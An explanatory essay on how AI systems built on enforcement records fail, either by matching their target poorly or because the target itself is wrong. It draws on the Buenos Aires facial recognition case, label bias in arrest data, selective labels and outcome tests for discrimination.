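# Capability errors and target errors in AI systems built on enforcement records

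## Capability errors, target errors and how enforcement records are made

Developers build most AI systems to match a target, such as a list of people or a set of past outcomes. A system can fail because it matches the target badly (a capability error) or because the target is wrong (a target error). In 2019, Buenos Aires's facial recognition system correctly identified Guillermo Ibarrola at a railway station. Police held him for six days over an armed robbery before a prosecutor noticed that someone had entered his identity number instead of that of another man named Guillermo Ibarrola (Rainforest Journalism Fund, *The Twisted Eye in the Sky Over Buenos Aires*, 2023).

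Wrong targets are a particular risk when the target comes from enforcement records, such as arrests, warrants, watchlists and findings of fraud. Agencies create these records in the course of their own work, so the records depend on whom the agency looked at as well as what people did. Systems built on them affect many people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges consult risk assessment tools, which typically estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime.

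Five terms are enough to describe what went wrong in Buenos Aires.

| Term | Meaning | In Buenos Aires |
|---|---|---|
| Intended outcome | What the people responsible say they want a system to find or bring about | The arrest of people with outstanding warrants |
| Record | An entry that an institution made in the course of its work | A line in the national warrants register |
| Target | The label, list or reward that developers build a system to match or maximise | The set of faces the system searches for |
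| Capability error | A gap between the system's output and its target | An alert for a passer-by who is not on the list, or no alert for someone who is |
| Target error | A gap between the target and the intended outcome | Ibarrola's face on the list |

Because of how the city assembled its list, a wrong identity number in the register could attach the wrong person's photograph to an entry. According to Human Rights Watch's *Argentina child suspects private data published online* (2020), an entry gives a name, an age, a national identity number, the alleged offence and the issuing authority. It has no photograph, so the system took its reference pictures from the population registry. The entry with Ibarrola's number was therefore matched to his picture. "The facial recognition system worked correctly, the database was wrong," he told the reporters. City officials acknowledged at least 140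 other database errors that led to police checks or arrests. Other target errors were introduced when people were loaded into the system. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) reports that a forensic examination found 15,459 people who had been loaded into it but were not listed in the register.

The matcher also made mistakes. The city government publicly cited error rates of 3% or higher, according to Human Rights Watch's *Facial recognition system and children's rights* (2020), a letter to the mayor. The letter describes both capability and target errors affecting children. Human Rights Watch calculated from US government laboratory tests that the supplier's algorithms falsely identified children aged 10 to 16 six times as often as adults aged 24 to 40, which is a capability error. It also found at least 166 children in the register, although the city had said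 there were none, which is a target error. A perfect matcher would have fixed only the capability error, and it would have stopped Ibarrola every time he passed a camera.

Researchers have several names for target error. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls it target specification bias, and *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls it target variable bias. "Bias" here has its statistical meaning, a systematic difference between the outcome people care about and the version of it in the data. When that difference is larger for one group than another, researchers usually call it label bias.

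### From an offence to a database entry

Label bias can arise even when nobody makes a typing mistake. Suppose that young men in two neighbourhoods are equally likely to force the back door of an empty house and run off when a light comes on. Four things have to happen for a burglary to appear in a police database and stay there, and each can go differently in the two neighbourhoods.

For a crime to enter police records, someone has to notice it and usually has to tell the police. The US government's victim survey asks a large sample of households about the crimes they have suffered, including those they never reported. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that victims or others reported about 48% of violent victimizations and about 30% of property victimizations to the police in 2024. They reported 75% of car thefts, 41% of burglaries and trespassing, and 25% of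 other thefts. Reasons for not reporting include fear of reprisal and the belief that the police would not or could not help. If residents of one neighbourhood expect less from the police than residents of another, a smaller share of the burglaries there will be recorded.

The share of crimes reported to police can also change while the crime rate stays the same. Tapp and Coen found no significant change in the robbery rate between 2023 and 2024, but the share of robberies reported to police rose from 42% to 73%. The 2024 figures come from half the usual sample, so the size of that increase is uncertain. Even so, someone with only the police count would have had trouble telling whether robbery or reporting had increased. *When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025) describes how the two main US crime measures, one from police agencies and one from the survey, can differ.

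Reported incidents enter the record because someone told the police, while discovered incidents enter it because officers were present. Discovered incidents increase with the number of patrols. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that policing and arrests tend to concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, which biases US crime data against Black citizens. A heavily patrolled neighbourhood whose residents distrust the police may have too many entries for drug possession, which rarely has a victim to report it, and too few for burglary, because fewer victims report it.

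Next, an officer has to decide how to act. An officer who catches the young man two streets away might arrest him, warn him or take him home to his parents, and only an arrest produces an arrest record. If officers tend to warn in one neighbourhood and arrest in the other, the arrest figures will differ even if the conduct is the same. Private lists also depend on such judgements. In April 2025 staff at a shop in Cardiff told Byron Long, 66, to leave because facial recognition had flagged him as a thief who had taken £75 of goods on an earlier visit. Shipton (2025) reports in *Shopper falsely accused following misuse of facial recognition technology* that he had bought £7 of cat treats and stolen nothing. Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition* attributes the accusation to human error, not a false match.

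The officer then has to choose a category. The victim survey counts a forced entry as burglary if the offender stole or tried to steal something, and as trespassing if he did not. Our young man took nothing, so an officer drawing a similar line must guess whether he meant to steal, and the guess may depend on who he is and where he lives. The category matters because developers later use it to pick their labels. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes how designers of risk tools must choose between arrests for any offence and arrests for violent offences, which are a more meaningful label but less common.

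Finally, the agency keeps or deletes the entry. British police databases have kept hundreds of thousands of images of people who were never charged or were later cleared, according to Liberty Investigates' *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*. The UK's biometrics commissioner, William Webster, objected to the practice in December 2024, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. Where police make more arrests that don't lead to a conviction, more innocent people stay on file. Removing old entries can change a database substantially. Amnesty International reports that a 2020 update cut Argentina's warrants register from 46,000 records to 33,000.

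Small differences between neighbourhoods multiply across the four steps. If each step were 20% more likely to produce or preserve a burglary entry in one neighbourhood than in the other, the first neighbourhood would end up with about twice as many entries (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.07) for the same number of burglaries.

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe this problem in general terms and call it measurement bias. Developers can rarely measure what they care about, so they use a measurable proxy, such as arrests for crime. Suresh and Guttag argue that if the proxy adds only random noise, a model with enough data will still learn roughly the right relationship. Problems arise when the proxy works differently for different groups. This can happen because one group is watched more closely. Factory workers under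 stricter monitoring, for example, will have more recorded errors than colleagues who make just as many. It can also happen because the data on one group are worse, as when doctors more often miss a condition in women. Finally, a label can oversimplify what it stands for, as a grade average does with a student's success.

Suresh and Guttag distinguish measurement bias from historical bias. Suppose past poverty and exclusion really had led to more burglary in one of the neighbourhoods. A perfect record would then show a real difference, and a system that acted on it might still do harm. The objection would be to the use of the system, or to the outcome its owners want, and correcting the record would not address it.

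### Why a test on the same records misses a target error

A watchlist is a target that someone can read through and correct. In other systems, the target is a column of labels that the model learns from. The developer gathers past cases, each with some facts about a person (such as age, address and earlier arrests) and a label (such as whether police arrested the person again within two years). A training program then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions match the labels as often as possible.

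A model could do well at this by memorising the cases, so the developer sets some aside before training and uses them only at the end. The test score measures how well the model's predictions match the labels of these held-out cases. It is a good check for capability errors, since a model that has memorised quirks of its training cases will do badly on new ones.

But the held-out labels come from the same enforcement process as the training labels. A burglar who was never caught appears in the test set as a man who did not reoffend, so a model scores better by rating him low-risk than by rating him correctly. Suppose that 20 of every 100 young men in each of two neighbourhoods break into a house, and that the records show 8 of them in the first neighbourhood and 4 in the second. A model that puts the risk at 8% and 4% will agree closely with the held-out records, but it will rate young men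 in the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous even though both groups offend at the same rate.

Such tests rest on what Tal calls the label-matching conception of accuracy, under which a model is fully accurate if, and only if, its outputs match every label. His main example shows that this conception can fail even when every label is true. In the 1990s a research team trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could decide whom to admit. The team's neural network predicted deaths well. A second model, trained on the same data, learned a rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. The deaths had been counted correctly, but doctors had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. The hospital needed to know who would die if all patients received equal treatment, but the recorded deaths reflected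 the different treatment patients had received. Arrest records have the same flaw, since who gets arrested depends partly on how people are policed.

Audits for unfairness can have the same problem. A well-known investigation by the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, wrongly gave high scores to Black defendants more often than to white ones. Suresh and Guttag point out that such evaluations use rearrest as the label, so a high score counted as wrong if no new arrest followed. The finding may well be right, but it also depends on police records to identify errors.

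Liu and colleagues describe a widely used algorithm for choosing patients for extra care. Its scores looked well calibrated across racial groups when evaluators compared them with later medical costs. But Black patients tended to incur lower costs than equally ill white patients because they had poorer access to care. Researchers exposed the error by comparing the scores with more direct measures of health, which revealed large disparities.

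Some cases never get a label. A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns whether he would have missed it if released. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because an institution learns outcomes only for the cases it chose to act on or, here, the people it chose to release.

### What each error calls for

The distinction matters because the two kinds of error need different repairs. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more women than men, so she collects more pictures of women, and the gap shrinks. The other has a model that seldom rates women as suitable for a job. He also collects more records of women, but the results don't change, because his labels are ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and the new ratings have the same bias as the old ones. Collecting more data changes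 which people are in the dataset, but not the process that labels them.

A capability error calls for a better model or better data, while a target error calls for a different label, a corrected list or no system at all. Ibarrola's case required correcting one number, and the health-care algorithm needed a label that tracked illness more closely than cost does. Choosing a new label is harder in criminal justice. Liu and colleagues distinguish outcomes that an agency could measure if it paid for the work, such as a patient's health needs, from outcomes that nobody can observe directly, such as all the crime a person commits. For the second kind, a developer may find only another proxy, and it is then fair to ask whether to build the system at all. Courts suspended the Buenos Aires system in 2022, and it was still off when Amnesty International published its report. The main problems to emerge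 in the case included the poor quality of the register, weak oversight and use beyond the legal limits.

Developers face the same choice when they let an AI system learn its objective from past decisions. It is hard to define precisely what counts as a suspicious claim or a helpful answer, so developers can collect examples of what people decided, such as which claims investigators opened or which answers reviewers preferred, and train a system to favour the same things. Often they first train a reward model, which learns from the decisions how to score an AI's outputs, and then use its scores to train the AI. These decisions are also records, and they depend on what the people making them noticed, had time for and took seriously. Suresh and Guttag mention that doctors' painkiller prescriptions have been used as a stand-in for patients' pain. A system that took its objective from those prescriptions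 would learn to treat the pain that doctors believed their patients had.

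## What happens when a model gets better at matching a biased record

Developers improve a model by giving it more cases, more facts about each case or more computing power, and they usually judge the result by how well it matches held-out records. If those records are biased, a better match can reduce the harm the system does, leave it unchanged or increase it, depending on how the capability error and the target error combine.

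### The error as a sum

Write X for the facts a model has about a person and f(X) for its prediction. Y is what the record shows (1 for an arrest, 0 for none), and Y* is the intended outcome (1 if the person offended, 0 if not). E[Y | X] is the average of Y among people with the same facts, which here means the share of them with an arrest on record. E[Y* | X] is the share of them who offended. Then:

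f(X) − E[Y* | X] = (f(X) − E[Y | X]) + (E[Y | X] − E[Y* | X])

The left side is the model's total error. The first bracket on the right is the capability error, and the second is the target error. The equation holds for every model because it only adds and subtracts E[Y | X].

In the neighbourhood where 20 of every 100 young men break into a house, the records show 8 of them. A crude model that puts the risk at 12% has a capability error of +4 points and a target error of −12, so its estimate is 8 points too low. A better model that predicts 8% has no capability error but is 12 points too low. The crude model is closer to the truth because its two errors partly cancel. If it had predicted 5%, improving it to 8% would have brought it closer to the truth.

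More data and larger models reduce only the capability error. Training pushes predictions towards the records, and under the usual squared-error penalty the best possible prediction is E[Y | X]. A large model trained on many cases gets close to that value. The target error doesn't depend on the model f, so changing the model cannot affect it. New cases from the same police force don't reduce it either, because they reflect the same recording habits.

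*Hierarchical Bayesian models to mitigate systematic disparities in prediction with proxy outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) proves a related result for linear regression. A regression fitted to a proxy has at least the error of one fitted to the true outcome, plus an amount that depends on how the recording errors vary with the predictors and with the outcome.

*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) divides the error more finely, with separate terms for mismeasured inputs, a mismeasured outcome, an imperfect model and chance events that no model could predict. The two-part sum leaves out chance because it compares the prediction with the average for similar people, not with what one person did.

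### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom have offended. Police watch A more closely. Their list has 135 names: 60 offenders and 40 innocent people from A, and 30 offenders and 5 innocent people from B.

A useless system flags 135 people at random, so only one flag in ten falls on an offender, which is the offenders' share of the population. A perfect system flags exactly the people on the list.

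| | Random flags | Perfect match to the list |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders flagged | 13.5 | 90 |
| Innocent people flagged in A | 60.75 | 40 |
| Innocent people flagged in B | 60.75 | 5 |
| Innocent people flagged, total | 121.5 | 45 |
| Ratio of A to B among innocent people flagged | 1:1 | 8:1 |

By most measures the perfect system is much better, since it catches more offenders and flags fewer innocent people, even in A. But innocent residents of A and B used to face the same risk of being flagged, and now those in A face eight times the risk of those in B. A court looking for discrimination might object to that ratio, though an innocent resident of A choosing between the two systems would pick the perfect one. The comparison also depends on what the system replaces. If the alternative is to flag nobody, all 40 wrongful flags in A are new.

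Suppose that a camera system searches only for the 135 listed faces, that all of these people walk past a camera, and that the system never mistakes an unlisted person for a listed one. Its true-positive identification rate is the share of people on the watchlist whom it recognises when they pass. At a rate of 50%, it flags 45 offenders and 22.5 wrongly listed people. At 95%, it flags 85.5 offenders and 42.75 wrongly listed people. Group A receives 18 of the 20.25 extra wrongful flags. The ratio of wrongful flags between the groups stays at 8:1, and one flag in three is still wrong.

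The two cases have different results because the weaker systems made different mistakes. Random flagging picked out many innocent people who were not on the list, and better matching spared them. The camera system's only mistakes were missed faces, including some of people who should never have been on the list, so better matching led to more wrongful stops. Real systems, like the one in Buenos Aires, make both kinds of mistake. In this example, a better matcher would reduce wrongful stops overall if it also prevented more than 20.25 false alerts for unlisted passers-by.

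### When accuracy deepens the harm and when it helps

Better matching leads to more wrongful stops when the list has wrong entries, nobody corrects it and officers act on every match. The result can reverse if any of these conditions changes. If officers checked the paperwork before each stop and caught 60% of the wrong entries, the 95% system would produce 17.1 wrongful stops, fewer than the 50% system produces without checks. If police deleted an entry as soon as a stop proved it wrong, the 95% system would leave about two wrong entries after one pass and the 50% system would leave 22 or 23. But if stops create new entries, a model retrained on them can drift further from the truth.

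Matching the record better also helps when the record differs from the truth only by random noise. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that extra information then generally improves predictions of both the true value and the record.

For yes-or-no labels, the pattern of the mistakes matters. *Ground(less) Truth* separates uniform errors, which are equally likely for everyone, from errors whose rate depends on the true answer and errors whose rate depends on facts about the person. If police miss offenders more often than they list innocent people, for example, a model trained for accuracy will give biased estimates of offending. It can still put people in the right order. Let a be the chance that an innocent person gets an entry and b the chance that an offender escapes one. Then:

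recorded risk = a + (1 − a − b) × true risk

As long as the error rates a and b add up to less than 1, people with a higher true risk also have a higher recorded risk. An agency with 50 places on a support programme could therefore use the record to pick the 50 people at highest true risk, even though every percentage was wrong, and a model that matched the record better would pick them more reliably. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) uses this kind of linear error model. It shows that an analyst can work out both error rates by knowing the true and recorded risks at two points with different true risks.

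In the worked example, if the chance of an entry within a group depends only on whether the person offended, recorded risk ranks people correctly within each group but not across groups. In A, a is 4.4% and b is 40%, while in B they are 0.6% and 70%. A resident of A with a true risk of 10% has a recorded risk of 10%, but a resident of B needs a true risk of about 32% to get the same score. A system that ranked both groups on one scale would place less risky people in A above many riskier people in B, and it would do so more consistently as it got better at matching the record.

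### When an extra fact makes the prediction worse

Adding facts about each person changes X, so it can change the target error as well as the capability error. Suppose a model has no information about the people in groups A and B, not even which group they belong to. Its best prediction for everyone is the average rate on the list, 6.75%. If a developer adds group membership, the model will predict 10% for A and 3.5% for B, which fits the list better. But the true rate is 10% in both groups, so the first model was 3.25 points too low for everyone, while the new one is right for A and 6.5 points too low for B. The average miss is the same, but the average squared error, which weights large misses more heavily, has doubled from 10.6 to 21.1.

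Zanger-Tishler and colleagues worked out when this happens in general. They compare a simple model that uses facts X with a complex model that uses X and a further fact Z. Both predict the record as well as their facts allow. Adding Z changes the average squared error on the true outcome by

V − 2C

where V is the amount by which Z reduces the squared error on the record. C is the average covariance between the complex model's prediction and the true outcome among people with the same X. A covariance is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

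V is never negative, so a Z that improves the fit to the record always makes predictions of the truth worse if C is zero or negative. For a single predictor with a straight-line effect, this means Z is better left out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it has no relationship with the true outcome, or if it goes up with the record and down with the true outcome, or the reverse. A weak relationship in the right direction isn't enough to justify including Z, because C has to be more than half of V. Developers can calculate how Z relates to the record from their data, but they usually have to assume how it relates to the true outcome.

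The main example is a defendant's neighbourhood. Suppose that men with a criminal record commit an average of six offences a year in each of two neighbourhoods. Police make an arrest for one offence in two in the first neighbourhood, which is heavily policed, and for one in five in the second. One such man from each neighbourhood was arrested twice last year, which suggests that the first man committed about four offences and the second about ten. If both move halfway back towards the average, the first will commit five offences next year and the second eight, but police will arrest the first about 2.5 times and the second about 1.6 times. A model trained on arrests would be right to use the neighbourhood to predict more arrests for the first man, but anyone who read its score as a measure of offending would wrongly conclude that he will commit more offences than the second.

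Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated this situation with standardised variables. They set three parameters to 0.4: the effect of policing on arrests, the effect of offending on arrests, and the persistence of offending over time. According to an appendix to their 2023 preprint, if neighbourhood has no effect on offending, then among people with the same past arrests its covariance is about +0.31 with future arrests and −0.064 with future offending. Including neighbourhood therefore improves predictions of arrests but worsens predictions of offending. With these settings, the formula implies that including it improves predictions of offending only when its correlation with offending exceeds about 0.38.

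The researchers then analyzed 25,918 real felony arrests made in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and the number of earlier arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knew which of these people had actually reoffended, so the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The simpler model ranked people better when, at a given age and number of arrests, those from heavily policed districts were less likely to offend. The fuller model ranked them better when those from heavily policed districts were sufficiently more likely to offend. The simulation cannot establish which assumption is true of that county, but it shows that the choice of predictors depends on which one is.

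Medical data gave a firmer test, because they include a direct measure of need. The test returned to the health-care algorithm that treated cost as a stand-in for illness, using a synthetic version of the patient data which preserves the statistical relationships in the original. Two models learned to predict future costs. One used 150 predictors, which covered past costs, demographics and current health. The other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

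Richer inputs can cause the same problem when a model reads whole documents. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used 1,112 master's applications that admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth and made a biased copy by raising men's scores and lowering women's. They converted each application's documents into about 1,000 numbers, mostly with a general-purpose language model, and trained a model to predict the biased scores from them. An applicant's gender could be predicted almost perfectly from these numbers, even though the researchers had left out the gender field. When the added bias averaged 2.5 points in each direction, almost no women remained in the top 20%. Their formula implies that, at this level of bias, an application edited to look male would score about 3.9 points more than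 the same one edited to look female.

An alternative model used 396 features that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations. It matched the biased scores less well but the original scores better. A model with both sets of inputs matched the biased scores better than one with only the staff's features, but it predicted the original scores less well. The staff's features had some advantage in this test because they came from the office whose scores counted as the truth. Islev and colleagues note that biased labels can still distort the weight a model gives to a legitimate feature. For example, if women do more public service, a model trained on scores biased against women may undervalue public service.

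A model can reproduce a group bias only if its inputs at least partly reveal the group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* supports this with experiments that changed positive labels to negative for one group in the training data, then tested on unaltered labels. In a set of chest X-rays, from which a model could identify a patient's gender almost perfectly, changing 20% of women's positive labels widened the gap in detection rates from 1 percentage point to 9. Changing all of them widened it to 48. In the COMPAS data, where the other inputs reveal race much less clearly, even changing all of one group's positive labels had no significant effect on the gap.

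The same experiments tested the usual advice to collect more data on a disadvantaged group. With 20% of the group's positive labels changed, the gap was smaller in six of eight settings when the group was left out of training than when it was included. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence for excluding anyone, but they suggest that adding people with biased labels often brings little benefit.

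### Modelling how the record was made

Leaving out a predictor throws away information. Mikhaeil and colleagues propose keeping it and modelling how the record was produced. In their hierarchical Bayesian measurement model, true offending is an unobserved variable. One set of equations describes how offending varies with neighbourhood, and another describes how offending and policing together produce arrests. The analyst gives each unknown quantity a prior, a range of plausible values chosen before looking at the data. The program finds the combinations of values that fit both the priors and the arrests.

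When tested on the simulation by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, the measurement model predicted offending better than ordinary regressions with and without neighbourhood as a predictor, at every strength of the link between neighbourhood and offending. It did about as well as a regression trained on the true outcomes. Both ordinary regressions systematically over- or underpredicted offending depending on how heavily police patrolled a neighbourhood, but the measurement model did not.

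Those results depend on strong assumptions. The equations had the same form as the ones that generated the data. Nobody can work out from arrests alone how neighbourhood affects offending or how offending leads to arrest, so the researchers gave both quantities narrow priors centred on the correct values. They also assumed that they knew how much offending varies between people. When they deliberately used wrong values, the predictions got worse, and a wrong value for the effect of neighbourhood on offending brought back the neighbourhood bias. People disagree about that value in real police work.

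The method is better supported when someone has measured the errors in the record. About 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. So if 10 of every 100 people in each group had a diagnosis, roughly 14 uninsured people and 12 insured people would actually have diabetes. Mikhaeil and colleagues used these published rates to set a higher threshold for diagnosis among uninsured people, and they assumed that nobody had a false diagnosis. When they checked the predictions against blood tests from a national health survey, their model had estimated risk accurately for both groups. Ordinary regressions on diagnoses underestimated risk, and adding insurance status made the underestimate worse for uninsured people.

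Police have no test for crime comparable to a blood test for disease. Mikhaeil and colleagues accept that the true crime rate cannot be known and that any prediction of crime from arrests depends on prior beliefs about crime. Their method lets users vary those beliefs and see how much the predictions change. If a defendant's risk score goes from low to high across a reasonable range of assumptions, a judge has good reason not to rely on it.

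Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, are more optimistic. They prove that a developer can correct the bias by giving some training cases more weight than others, without changing any labels. Their proof also assumes that true labels exist and that someone who meant to be accurate but was biased against certain groups overwrote them.

### Why biased labels are harder to repair than biased features

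Errors can occur in a model's inputs as well as in the labels it learns to predict. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call errors in the inputs "feature bias" and argue that they are much easier to deal with than errors in the labels.

In one example, a white and a Black defendant have sold drugs the same number of times and pose the same risk of violence. Police are more likely to arrest Black people for drug offences, so the Black defendant has more drug arrests, and a model that counts arrests will rate him as more dangerous. If the labels accurately record who went on to commit a violent crime, the data will show that a given number of drug arrests predicts less violence among Black defendants than among white ones. If the developer then includes race in the model or fits a separate model for each group, training will automatically reduce the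 weight on Black defendants' drug arrests.

This works because accurate labels make the target error zero. Distorted inputs may be less informative, but a model that fits the labels well will allow for the distortion. When the labels are biased, the same repair backfires. Adding membership in group A or B to the model's inputs let it copy the bias in the list, and nothing in the training data could have corrected it. Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning".

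The repair for feature bias is legally risky, since US courts look closely at any government decision that explicitly uses race. Dropping information can also do harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants only by postcode and ignores their income and credit history. Its risk scores could be right on average for each postcode while the bank turned away creditworthy Black applicants from poorer areas. Their warning is consistent with the later finding that extra predictors can hurt, because income and credit history help to predict who will actually repay a loan, and the bank's records show fairly directly who did.

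To reduce label bias, Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend choosing an outcome that the record captures well. For example, a missed loan payment is the event a lender cares about, so the label and the intended outcome are nearly the same. In criminal justice, they suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead of drug crime, because violent-crime arrests may be less racially biased. That would reduce the target error only if police record violence more evenly than they record drug offences.

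## Why records alone do not show which error is present

Choosing a better label requires knowing what is wrong with the old one. A record of decisions rarely shows this, because the decisions depend on both what the institution wanted and how well it pursued it. Suppose police search 8 of every 100 drivers they stop from one group and 4 of every 100 from another. Any of several explanations could fit these rates. The officers may only want to find drugs and weapons, and know that drivers in the first group carry them more often. They may want the same thing but wrongly believe that the first group carries more. Or they may know that the groups are alike but search the first on weaker grounds, because they care less about troubling innocent people in it.

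A model trained on these searches would predict them equally well in all three cases, so its test score would not show which case is present. Accurate figures might change the behaviour of officers who are mistaken, but not of officers whose aim is biased. An AI system that learns its objective from the searches has the same difficulty distinguishing the cases. If the officers were mistaken, it should learn to look for contraband and ignore their mistake. If it instead treats the mistake as a preference, it will learn that searching the first group is worthwhile in itself. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) draw similar distinctions for bail, where unequal treatment can come from accurate use of group averages, from preferences or from inaccurate stereotypes.

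### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the problem mathematically. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. The resulting behaviour is a policy π, a rule that gives the action taken in each situation, so that

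p(R) = π

An observer sees a policy π and wants to know the reward function R behind it. The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. One such planner ignores its reward function and always produces π, which proves the theorem. Any goal is therefore compatible with any behaviour. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

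Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. They then show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and follows π by habit.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
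- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing what π prescribes and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program can build each of these from π with a few extra instructions, and any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce π anyway. This holds for programming languages in which those instructions are short. By a similar argument, reversing the signs of both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish police who try to find contraband from police who try to avoid finding it and are consistently bad at avoiding it.

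A sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones because it would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, such as how much officers overestimate the risk from one group at night. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim with evidence from psychology but call it a conjecture.

They conclude that an observer needs beliefs about what people probably want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone cannot supply these "normative assumptions". People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree on them. A common one in AI research is that people usually choose the better option and make random mistakes. This assumption fails when mistakes are systematic, because a learner will treat a mistake that officers repeat every day as something they want. A force's written policy can help, but only if one assumes it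 is sincere.

The theorem rules out learning a goal without any assumptions. It leaves open how much could be learned with a few modest ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann hope would be enough to infer the rest from data.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even when everyone agrees on the goal, the record may lack the outcomes needed to judge how well an institution pursued it. Searches produce selective labels because police learn what a driver was carrying only if they search the car. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) analyses the same difficulty in bail decisions.

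Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 60 of them and jails the other 40. Of the 60 released, 12 miss their court date, a rate of 20%. The rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 12%, if all 40 jailed defendants would have come to court, to 52%, if none would have.

A model trained on the released defendants will predict 20% for everyone. That is correct only if the jailed defendants were as likely to miss court as the released ones. But the judge met these people, and may have noticed that one had relatives in the courtroom and another could not give an address. If 20 of the 40 jailed defendants would have missed court, a court that released all 100 on the model's advice would see 32 absences instead of the predicted 20.

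*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made very small loans. When the AI system would have refused a loan that a loan officer had approved, D'Amour could look up whether the borrower repaid. When it would have approved a loan that the officer had refused, there was no loan and so no repayment record. He could therefore check whether the system was right only where it was stricter than the loan officers.

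The data can also omit what a decision-maker knew. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) tried to summarise the decisions of judges in Harris County, Texas, in a few simple rules. Depending on the judge, between 2% and 33% of cases did not fit. The researchers read the hearing records and other documents for a sample of these cases and traced every one to a mistake in the data or a form, charges outside the county that the dataset omitted, or details that the judge had mentioned but nobody had coded. An analyst with only the dataset might have thought the judges were erratic.

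Statisticians can sometimes correct for missing outcomes by giving more weight to the rare cases that have them. This requires every kind of person to have some chance of getting a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely true, since people whom every judge would jail never appear among the released. One response is to treat a decision on which experts consistently agree as the correct label. This assumes that experts are right when they agree, so a prejudice they all share would be recorded as correct.

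### How outcome tests mislead

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test as a way to detect bias without knowing everything the decision-maker knew. It compares how often police searches of each group find something, rather than how often police search each group. If searches of Black drivers succeed less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence. According to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), the outcome test has become one of the most popular ways to look for discrimination.

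*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows how the outcome test can indicate bias when officers apply the same standard to everyone. In its example, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can tell higher-risk drivers from lower-risk ones, and they search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. If each group has 100 higher-risk drivers, officers will search those 200 people and find contraband on 75 white drivers and 50 Black drivers. Because searches of Black drivers succeed less often, the test will indicate bias against them, although the threshold was 10% for both groups.

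The test goes wrong because it averages over everyone who was searched, including people far above the threshold, while bias would show up among drivers whom officers only just decided to search. This problem is called infra-marginality. *Racial bias in bail decisions*, by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, therefore looks at marginal defendants, those whom a judge only just decides to release. If marginal white defendants get into more trouble after release than marginal Black defendants, judges have been holding Black defendants to a stricter standard.

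Opposite biases can produce the same search and success rates, so those rates alone can't always show which bias is present. Simoiu and colleagues describe two imaginary towns where police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% of the red searches and 44% of the blue ones. In the first town, officers search red drivers who seem at least 30% likely to have contraband but require 35% for blue drivers, so they are biased against red drivers. In the second, the thresholds are 30% for red and 25% for blue, so they are biased against blue drivers. The rates still match because innocent and guilty blue drivers are easier to tell apart in the second town.

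Simoiu and colleagues developed a threshold test that estimates both the spread of risk in each group and the threshold that officers apply. Each group in each police department has three unknowns (the average risk, its spread and the threshold) but only two observed figures (the search rate and the success rate). To reduce the number of unknowns, they assume that average risk and spread each combine one effect for the driver's race with another for the department. With 100 departments and four groups, this assumption reduces the unknowns from 1,200 to 606, fewer than the 800 observed figures.

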